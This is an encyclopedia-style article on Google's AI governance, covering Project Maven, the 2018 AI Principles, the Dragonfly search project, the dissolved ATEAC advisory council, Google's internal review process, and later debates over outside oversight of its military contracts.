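# Google's external AI council (ATEAC), Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

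## Project Maven, the AI Principles, Dragonfly and the external council

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a panel of eight outside experts that Google appointed in 2019 to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Google announced the panel on 26 March and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. The council was meant to supplement an internal system, begun in 2018, in which employees and executives check AI projects against the company's published AI Principles. The internal system continued without the council.

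The principles came out of a staff protest over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Less than eight weeks after Google published them, staff began a second protest, over Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was developing for China. These events bear on the unresolved question of how far the public can rely on a company to judge its own work.

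### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, into military use quickly. American drones were recording more footage each day than analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to pick out vehicles and other objects in the video, in as many as 38 categories. In March 2018, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, revealed that Google was taking part. It added that Maven could track individual people from place to place, and that the military had reportedly been using it against the Islamic State since December.

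A Google spokesperson said the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The Defense Department would not discuss Google's role, so the public had only Google's description of it at that point.

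Most Google employees first learned of Project Maven when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list, about a week before the press report. Some were outraged that Google would lend its resources to drone surveillance. Others thought the project raised ethical questions about machine learning that the company should discuss. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons.

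The staff who objected wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Greene's assurances ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. Their letter, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted, described Maven as a customised surveillance engine that detects vehicles, tracks their movements and passes the results to the Defense Department. The disagreement was about how much responsibility Google would bear for what others did with its technology. An analyst who finds a vehicle in drone footage may be supplying a target, even if someone else flies the drone and fires the weapon.

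In their letter, the signers demanded that Google cancel the contract immediately and that it draft, publish and enforce a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They gave practical reasons (damage to the brand, trouble hiring) and a moral one, that Google could not hand responsibility for its technology to third parties.

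*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April 2018, including those of dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by May, and later reports put the total slightly above that.

Greene made the first concession within days, at a staff meeting in the second week of April. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018), citing the news site Defense One, reports that she said Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology and would take on no more work like Maven until they were in place. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the Maven contract without them. A senior defence official had called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further Pentagon work for Google, and some employees left the meeting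 worried about the company's interest in JEDI, a large military cloud-computing contract.

Despite the promise, a group of employees resigned in May, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the number at a dozen, as most accounts do. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports "dozens", which is probably too high. Besides opposing Maven, some of those leaving objected to Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and had concerns about diversity, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. More than 1,000 academics signed their own petition.

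On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not seek to extend its Maven work. The letter had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but the company kept working on it until it expired in 2019.

Staff had won most of what they wanted, though they may have suffered for it later. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company afterwards clamped down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Most employees had first heard of Maven through a mailing list.

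### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published the promised principles on the Google blog on 7 June 2018, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern research and products and affect business decisions. They consist of seven objectives against which Google would assess its AI applications and four kinds of application it would not pursue.

Under the objectives, AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and meet good standards of safety and testing. It should also be accountable to people and subject to their direction and control, be designed to respect privacy, and uphold scientific excellence. Under the seventh objective, Google should make AI available only for uses that accord with the other principles.

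Most of these are aims that few people would dispute, but the first and the last contain practical rules. Under the first, Google proceeds where it believes the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. The last gives reviewers four factors for judging a technology with many uses: how close it is to a harmful use, or how easily someone could adapt it to one; whether it is unique or widely available; how large its impact will be; and whether Google is providing a general tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom.

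Project Maven shows how much these factors leave open to interpretation. Google said it was supplying open-source interfaces that anyone could obtain, which would count in the project's favour on two of the four factors. The protesting staff called the same work a customised surveillance engine, which would count against it.

The four exclusions are stricter in form:

1. Technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to. Where there is a "material risk of harm", Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add suitable safety constraints.
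2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The scope of each exclusion depends on a qualifying phrase. The first is hardly an exclusion, since it permits harmful technology when Google judges the benefits large enough. The second, because of the words "principal purpose", allows a system that helps people to injure others if its main purpose is something else. Kelleher pointed out on the day that it was unclear which weapons the phrase covered.

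It is also unclear whether the second exclusion would have stopped Maven. Sorting images does not injure anyone, and a company lawyer could argue that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. A critic could answer that "implementation" refers to how a customer uses a system, and that finding targets "directly" facilitates injury. The text supports either reading. The staff letter had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", a much broader term that would have covered Maven with little dispute.

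Pichai named no treaty or institution whose norms would count as "internationally accepted," and governments disagree about what surveillance is acceptable. Kelleher noted that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time. The surveillance exclusion also permits any surveillance that stays within those norms. The fourth exclusion does refer to law, but it applies to a technology's purpose, so a product with a lawful purpose and foreseeable abuses could pass.

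Pichai wrote that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He also said Google would look for more such work.

Google left room to change the rules. In the blog post, Pichai spoke of a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The standing text, Google's *AI Principles*, went further, stating directly under the four exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google rewrote the principles in February 2025 and dropped the list.

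The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge. Castelino doubted whether the principles were enough to hold the company to account or keep it out of another project like Maven. The wording is so open that its effect depends heavily on who interprets it. Google had its own staff and executives interpret it, in the review groups described in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*.

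### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew, citing the government's limits on free speech and the hacking of its systems. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported from confidential documents that the company was preparing to return. Work on the project, code-named Dragonfly, had begun in spring 2017.

Programmers had built an Android app that would detect websites blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter, and remove them from the search results. The documents listed the BBC and Wikipedia among the examples. For some "sensitive queries" the app would show no results, and the same blacklists would apply to image search and suggested searches. Google had already demonstrated the app to Chinese officials.

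In November, The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reported that the blacklisted terms included "human rights" and "student protest", and that the app would link each person's searches to a phone number and track the phone's location. That brought Dragonfly close to the AI Principles' exclusion on surveillance as well as the one on human rights.

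Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project. Later in August about 1,400 of them signed a letter of protest, whose text is in Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*. Google had decided on Dragonfly in secret and pressed on with it after publishing the AI Principles, they wrote, which made it clear that "the Principles alone are not enough". They had four demands:

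- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, with a real say for staff in choosing them;
- enough openness for employees to make an ethical choice about what they worked on;
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and Airgap GCP, a Google cloud project.

By August staff had the written policy they had wanted in April, and they were asking who would apply it and whether anyone else would see the reasoning. At least one employee, the researcher Jack Poulson, resigned over the project. Mind Matters (2018) reported his departure but got his first name wrong.

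The November article also described what happened to Dragonfly's reviewers. Google normally requires legal, privacy and security reviews before it launches any product. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, was assigned to write the privacy review in January 2017. He said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions," when he heard what the reviewers planned to examine, including whether the system would be secure against state hackers.

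Zunger and his colleagues went ahead anyway, and concluded in their report that Google would be expected to operate as part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it difficult or impossible to resist official requests there. Zunger meant to present these findings to Pichai and other leaders. The meeting was postponed several times, and when it took place in late June 2017, nobody told him or the security team. He left Google that year for another job, and said he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise.

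Google replied the same day, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google spokesperson's statement re concerns over Project Dragonfly* (2018). The spokesperson said that Dragonfly was exploratory and that many privacy and security engineers had been consulted. A launch would depend on a full, final privacy review, which the spokesperson called "non-negotiable" and said the project had never reached.

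The two accounts are mostly compatible. Google could have consulted reviewers and still kept their conclusions from the decision-makers, and the spokesperson did not address the June meeting. Zunger spoke on the record, and three people still at Google corroborated what he said about Beaumont, which makes the account fairly strong, although his own knowledge stops in 2017. The description of the project as "exploratory" is harder to accept, because staff working on it told The Intercept that they had orders to be ready for a launch between January and April 2019.

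The Intercept reported in *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) that a privacy dispute stopped Dragonfly. Engineers had been collecting search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which results the app should censor. Company rules required the privacy team to review such analysis, but the team learned of it only when The Intercept exposed it in August. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google barred the engineers from using the data. Two sources said this "effectively ended" the work.

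The internal check that eventually worked was an older privacy procedure, not a review under the AI Principles, and it worked only after a journalist told the reviewers what their colleagues were doing. Google was also under heavy outside pressure by then. Fourteen human rights groups had condemned the project, and Vice President Mike Pence had called on the company to end it.

Google was slow to say that Dragonfly was over. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress that there were no plans to launch it "right now". In March 2019, according to TechSpot (2019), employees reported some 900 changes to the project's code since December, and Google dismissed their report as "wholly inaccurate speculation". On 16 July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills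 Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

### The external council

Google turned to outsiders while Dragonfly's fate was still unclear. The announcement of ATEAC came from Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist at Carnegie Mellon University
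- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences
- De Kai, a language-technology researcher in Hong Kong
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, an automation company working in energy and defence
- Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics at Oxford
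- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

The council was to meet four times during 2019, starting in April, to discuss hard cases under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. The council's role was purely advisory. Walker wrote of "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and gave the council no power to block a project or demand information about one. Critics soon objected to this design, but the first controversy was over the council's membership.

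Within a week, Acquisti, one of the eight invitees, had declined. Meanwhile, Google employees were circulating a petition to remove James, citing her positions on gay and transgender people. Bergen (2019) reported hundreds of signatures in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, while other counts range from 2,300 to 2,500.

On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post. The company said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it was "going back to the drawing board". It promised to find different ways of getting outside opinions.

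## Google's position: written principles applied by internal review

In December 2018 Google said it had kept the AI Principles "intentionally high-level" so that they would fit new technologies and circumstances. Because the principles are general, someone has to decide how each applies to a particular project, which one gives way when two conflict, and which safeguards would reduce the risk.

Giving that job to insiders has advantages. They can examine a confidential product while its designers can still change it, and they know what the technology can do. Senior executives, unlike outside advisers, can also stop a launch. And the work is constant. Google's reviewers completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, far more than a council meeting a few times a year could have handled.

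Google meant ATEAC to add to this system, not replace it. In its December post, the company promised a group of external experts "to complement" internal governance. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, recalled that members expected to spend their whole first meeting testing a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted. The decision-makers stayed in place when ATEAC ended, which explains the title of an article The Star published that month, *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around*.

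### How a review works

The system that Google announced in December 2018 had three groups:

- The Responsible Innovation team ran the reviews from day to day and made the first assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time.
- Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies and their uses.
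- A council of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), took the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

In a presentation to a Japanese ministry, Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), the company broke a review into four steps:

1. Intake. Any employee can request a review, and reviewers also look through a pipeline of upcoming projects. They pick out the principles that apply.
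2. Analysis. Reviewers consider the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms, and look for precedents among past cases.
3. Adjustment. Internal specialists in fields such as privacy and security give advice, the project team runs technical tests, and the team changes its approach. Reviewers may also consult outside experts.
4. Decision. The central team decides whether Google should pursue the project. If a difficult issue could affect several products, the executive council decides. The outcome can become a precedent.

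A one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, puts the decision before the adjustment. In that order, reviewers may approve a project based on changes that nobody has made yet, whereas if adjustment came first, they would rule on the project as its team had revised it. Google describes both charts as simplified and notes that each review is unique, so practice probably varied.

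Google likens its use of precedents to case law. Past cases should help reviewers treat similar projects alike and save them from arguing each question again. Unlike court judgments, however, Google's decisions are not public, except for the few it has chosen to describe.

By 2021 the system had grown from half a dozen full-time employees to hundreds of people who took part in some way. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) arranges them in three tiers. The first tier is the product teams, which have their own specialists in privacy, user research and safety. The second contains the Responsible Innovation team and several specialised bodies, including a Health Ethics Committee that Google set up in 2020. The ATRC is the top tier, a "rotating committee" of senior product, research and business executives that also sets policies for multiple product areas.

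Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two second-tier committees. One reviewed Cloud's AI products by assessing each product's opportunities and harms under every principle, discussing them in a live meeting and producing a plan to make the product comply. The other reviewed early-stage deals in which a customer wanted custom AI. Its members were four senior executives, who all had to agree on any decision. One member could therefore block a deal's approval but could not reject the deal alone. The committee could also escalate cases.

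The 2021 update says Google "encouraged" all employees to use the review process, a weaker word than "required". A team that saw no ethical problem in its project might not have asked for a review, and reviewers would then have had to find the project themselves.

In 2022 the central team adopted a new framework for assessing risk. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. By this definition, a minor harm that occurs millions of times can outweigh a grave but very rare one. Reviewers estimate the "inherent" risk, before any safeguards, to see which problems matter most. They then match safeguards to the risks and either approve the project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for more extensive rework.

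Reviewers also count the harm of not launching. Google's example is software that helps doctors diagnose disease. It may raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but withholding it could leave patients worse off. Counting this harm is sensible, though a product team could use the same reasoning to argue for launching almost anything useful. The formula has no scale for measuring harm and no score at which a project must stop, so much depends on the reviewers' judgment.

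That year Google also tried to clarify which surveillance its four exclusions ruled out, since one of them covered surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Its human rights staff surveyed the relevant standards with Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organisation that advises companies on human rights. Google concluded that acceptable surveillance must at least be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate. Under a pilot procedure, reviewers looked first at how a customer would use the technology, then at whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and finally at safeguards such as a contract term requiring face blurring.

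This made the exclusion more specific, four years after Google published it. The example in the 2022 update is Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images. A police or military customer would present a much harder case. Google also observed that governments sometimes look to the private sector for precedents on surveillance. If so, companies help create the norms that Google then uses to judge its own products.

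### Facial recognition

The fullest example of this review process began in 2018, when Google Cloud had to decide whether to sell a general-purpose facial recognition API (an interface that lets customers build a capability into their own software). Customers could have used it for many purposes, including surveillance. Cloud's product reviewers proposed holding it back until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The ATRC agreed and advised the team to focus on narrower products.

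Google was giving up sales that at least one rival was willing to make. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) noted in its *Comment on Google's Commitment Not to Sell a Facial Recognition Surveillance Product* that Amazon had told New York's city council a day earlier that it supplied its facial recognition product to a variety of government agencies. The ACLU called Google's announcement a victory for the employees who had pushed for the AI Principles.

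Cloud then developed a much narrower tool, the Celebrity Recognition API, which identifies famous people in video. During development, Google commissioned BSR to assess the human rights risks of facial recognition in media and entertainment. The ATRC approved the tool, and Google launched it on 30 October 2019. In *Google's Human Rights by Design*, Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) presented the tool as a model of building human rights into a product from the start. All three worked for BSR, so their praise is not independent.

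According to 9to5Google, a technology news site, Google gave access to the tool only to established media and entertainment companies, after checking them manually, and they could analyse only professionally produced video. The tool recognised a list of actors and athletes who appear on screen for a living. Customers could not add names to the list, and 9to5Google reported that celebrities could opt out.

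This case is good evidence for Google's position. Reviewers held back a product that had a market, executives supported them, and the decision shaped what Google built next. Outsiders can check part of the story because Google openly sold the narrower tool with its limits. However, Cloud's reviewers had proposed the restriction and the ATRC only had to agree, so the case does not show what happens when executives want a product and reviewers object, as Zunger's privacy team did over Dragonfly.

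### Other published decisions

Google Cloud built up precedents in its reviews of credit scoring. In 2019 its product committee decided that an AI product for judging creditworthiness could, with the data and technology of the time, disadvantage people by gender or race. The committee confirmed the decision in mid-2020. Cloud's deal committee also considered several requests for custom credit tools that year and rejected many. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in effect when Google published its 2021 update.

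An earlier case concerned a research paper on text-to-speech software that could learn a new voice from relatively little data. The method might help people who had lost their voices to illness, but it might also help fraudsters imitate someone or defeat a voice-activated lock. Google reported in 2019 that reviewers saw limited potential for misuse because the method needed good recordings and listeners could still tell the copy from the real speaker. Google published the paper but withheld the models and the code for training them. Both reasons depended on the technology of the time, so the case would be a weak precedent once voice copying improved.

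The same report describes Cloud AI Hub, a service where organisations could share AI components. Because outside organisations would supply much of the content, Google found it difficult to evaluate all of it against the principles. It launched the service anyway, with special terms of use, a plan for users to rate and curate the models, and a promise to remove harmful material.

In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write their own. The council allowed research to continue "cautiously" but decided that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. The decision followed a public dispute over a paper on these models by Timnit Gebru, a Google ethics researcher. By the end of 2022, LaMDA, a conversational model, had been through eleven reviews, covering concerns such as factual accuracy and people's tendency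 to see human traits in software. Google had by then let members of the public try it in a limited experimental app.

Reviewers were also cautious about images. Google at first blocked its text-to-image models, Imagen and Parti, from generating pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially since other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could reliably detect photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people whose faces were not photorealistic. It still declined to release Imagen to the public in 2022, citing social biases, including a tendency to produce people with lighter skin.

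A year later Google had changed its position. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value of realistic pictures of people to small businesses and creators, and chose to release the technology with testing and filters. Better safeguards may explain some of the change, and so may competition, since OpenAI had released its very popular chatbot, ChatGPT, in the meantime. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google workers believed the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

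Apart from such press reports, almost everything known about these decisions comes from Google, which chose the cases. Its reports give no full list of the projects that reviewers refused, so outsiders can't work out how often reviewers refuse projects, or whether they ever refuse one that senior executives badly want. The 2022 update says that most reviews end in approval if the team follows the reviewers' suggestions. That could mean that reviewers catch problems early enough to fix them, or that they rarely say no.

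The published cases may also leave out some refusals. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on internal records, that Google had left a military contest after an ethics review.

### Growth and reorganisation

The reviewers' workload grew as Google put AI into more of its products. The company counted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, more than double the number in 2022. Most concerned generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. Google said it now reviewed every generative AI project, a firmer rule than encouraging employees to come forward. It is hard to tell from these totals how strict the reviews were.

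In 2022 Google also moved its reviewers, the Responsible Innovation team, into its Office of Compliance and Integrity to govern all product areas more centrally. In 2023 it began to merge the reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, the company-wide system for controlling risks to its products and business. A common pre-launch process now checked early designs against existing law, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles.

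Merging the reviews probably made them harder for a product team to avoid. It also made the principles one test among several, most of them about compliance, meaning whether a product meets the rules that apply to it. Under the 2018 system, reviewers also considered whether Google should build the product at all.

Early in 2024 Google split up the Responsible Innovation team. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left, and about 90% of its members moved to Trust and Safety, which handles harmful content and abuse of Google's products. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, relaying a WIRED report based on four people familiar with the changes, reports that some employees doubted whether Google could still develop AI responsibly. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in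 a stronger form but declined to give details.

A larger reorganisation followed in April. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety. Pichai said that these moves would create clearer accountability, and that the wider reorganisation was meant to help Google work faster. Employees' arguments at work had led to the AI Principles, but in the same note he warned staff not to use the workplace to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

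Some product areas kept their own launch reviews. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) reports that Cloud also brought in Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to assess its management of AI risk against two published standards. An audit like this can show that a company has sound procedures, but not whether it was right to launch a given product.

After ATEAC, Google also sought outside advice one project at a time, as it had from BSR. For AlphaFold 3, a model released in 2024 that predicts the structure of biological molecules, it consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. None of ATEAC's eight invitees was a biologist, so consulting experts for each project was better for this purpose. But this method gave outsiders no standing role, and Google chose when to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the advice.

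### Who approves launches now

Google's recent descriptions of how it governs AI no longer mention the ATRC. The 2023 update referred in general terms to "senior-management oversight". According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI examine test results, safeguards and remaining risks, and then decide whether to launch.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews and several separate launch forums. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The report does not describe the council as having a role in approving launches, and again does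 not name the ATRC.

Google may have abolished the ATRC, renamed it or just stopped mentioning it. If the Launch Review forum has taken over the ATRC's decisions on models, the change is significant, because the ATRC drew its members from across Google, while the forum belongs to the laboratory that builds the models. The 2026 report does not say who sits on the forum.

The staff who assess the risks may be moving away from that laboratory. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, in a reorganisation due in early September. Pichai had justified the 2024 transfer by saying that such teams should work close to the models. The new arrangement would put this team closer to the company's lobbyists, and some people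 inside Google feared that it would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models.

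## The objections: outside oversight and democratic authority

Some critics of Google's internal reviews objected that nobody outside the company could hold it to its rules once they became expensive to keep. Others thought Google had no right to set limits on national defence, because in a democracy that is the elected government's job.

### The academics' letter

The case for outside oversight is older than the AI principles. In May 2018 academics published *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* in support of the staff protesting against Project Maven. They argued that Google was supplying engineering expertise as well as open-source software, and that this implicated it in targeted killing. They wrote that some American drone strikes targeted people because of patterns in surveillance data, not because of anything those people were known to have done.

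The academics did not expect the human review that Google had stressed to last, because once commanders trusted the software, it would be tempting to reduce or drop the review. Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the letter, said in Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018) that the legality of targeted killing was already in doubt and that automation would make it less accountable.

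The academics also objected that Google had entered military work "without subjecting itself to public debate or deliberation", although it held personal data on people all over the world, most of whom could not vote in the United States. They asked Google to end the contract, to keep its technology and its users' data out of military work, and to take no part in autonomous weapons and support a ban on them.

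Most of these demands were for promises that Google would have had to enforce itself. Only a legal ban would have bound the company from outside. The AI Principles that followed were also a self-enforced promise, but narrower than the ones demanded.

### A council without power

In 2019 critics found a similar weakness in ATEAC, which could only give advice. Piper (2019) broke the news of its closure in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. She called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position" (quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*) and doubted that four meetings a year were enough for members to understand Google's work.

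In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Piper wrote that a better board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and that Google would tell the public whether it had followed them and why. This was a fairly modest remedy, since Google could still have ignored the recommendations as long as it did so openly.

Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, told O'Brien and Lerman in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that companies were engaged in "ethics-washing", a show of ethics meant to ward off regulation. He thought Google should adopt binding commitments, with external oversight to enforce them. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on Maven, said government regulation would be necessary even if companies kept setting up boards.

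Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought such efforts were on the whole "a positive step rather than a fig leaf". He accepted that a chief executive would still choose which advice to use, and said the test would be how companies carried it out.

Joanna Bryson, who had intended to stay on the council, expected Google to listen because companies like it worry about liability and want to show that they tried to build their products properly, as she told O'Brien and Lerman before the council closed. Her argument is plausible where a court could hold a company liable for a faulty product, but weaker for classified military work, where the people harmed may never learn whose software was involved. After the council closed, she hoped that Google would find another way to discuss hard problems with outsiders.

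Nobody can know whether Google would have taken ATEAC's advice, but the critics were right that the council's powers were limited. Google's best answer to them is that its internal committees could refuse projects and sometimes did, including projects on facial recognition and credit scoring.

### Timnit Gebru

Critics of self-regulation cite Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020 as their main example of internal scrutiny failing. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team and was best known for showing that facial recognition works better on white people than on Black people. She and her colleagues had written a paper criticising large language models, a technology important to Google. Executives demanded that she retract it or take the Google authors' names off it.

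Gebru said Google fired her by email, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported both accounts but described her departure as a dismissal. Two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and a change of leadership. In January, Google locked the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, out of its corporate network.

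In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and the manager whom staff had criticised over Gebru's exit no longer oversaw those teams. In its report for that year, Google wrote that "a prominent researcher" had left, without naming Gebru, and that it had since changed its research review to make it more consistent and transparent. It had also appointed human resources specialists to review some sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff retention team.

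Under either account of her exit, Gebru left after executives tried to keep Google's name off criticism of its own technology. The company was paying researchers to find faults while deciding which faults they could publish. A company can have good reasons to hold back a paper, and because this dispute was about publishing research, it doesn't show that an AI Principles review let a harmful product through. The changes Google reported may have made its publication decisions fairer, but none gave anyone outside the company a say in them.

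### Trust and Alex Turner's framework

The argument returned in 2026, when Google negotiated an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defended a system that depends on trusted people. He told his biographer, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that he had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, meaning they would hold no matter who was in charge. He later decided to build "real trust" instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

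Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. This is a serious objection to outside oversight, because board members can be timid or badly informed, while a senior insider knows the technology and has influence with the chief executive.

Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, replied in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that an insider faces the same pressure as a board and has worse incentives. The insider owns shares and has friends in the company, and nobody outside sees what he argued for. Turner added that Hassabis began relying on trust only after Sundar Pichai refused to give DeepMind a semi-independent board.

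Turner conceded that Google's ethics review has "teeth that bite, at least sometimes", because the company had left a Pentagon drone contest after an ethics review. But he did not think this excused the agreement, because reviewers cannot weigh benefits against harms if the customer may put the technology to any lawful use without telling them which.

While still at Google, Turner had drafted an alternative, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It contains two rules:

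- The company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises real control over each attack. A system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate breaks the rule, even if someone nominally approves each one. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt.
- The AI may not turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who are not already specific subjects of investigation, with some exceptions for war zones.

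A seven-member review body would check contracts against these rules. The chief scientist would appoint the members, at least four of them from AI research and two from teams that work on government contracts. They would normally have ten business days to assess a sensitive contract before it took effect.

The body could delay a contract but not block it. If it found a breach, the deal would wait until the chief scientist or chief executive either began to fix the problem or explained in writing why the company would proceed anyway. All AI staff would receive a yearly report of how many times leaders had overruled the body. Employees could ask whether their own project was one of those cases, and if it was, the company could not require them to keep working on it. Leaders who wanted to change the body's structure would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

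The framework would therefore make breaking the rules embarrassing but not impossible. It moves Piper's idea of public recommendations inside the company, with the drawback that the public would not see the report. It also depends on the chief scientist choosing good members at the start. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind to oversee it, but Dean left Google in August 2026.

Google did not adopt even this proposal. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner had received no assessment by the time Google signed.

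### Staff as the check

Some critics have trusted employees more than any board. Common Dreams (2019) called the end of ATEAC "a win for collective action". One expert MIT Technology Review consulted at the time said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and that companies needed antagonists, not friendly partners. Another, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington, wanted Google to empower employees who stood with vulnerable groups.

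Staff pressure had worked against Maven, but employees can only protest projects they know about, and Google had kept Dragonfly secret from most of them. Their campaign against Kay Coles James also led Google to close ATEAC, its one standing source of outside advice, with no replacement ready.

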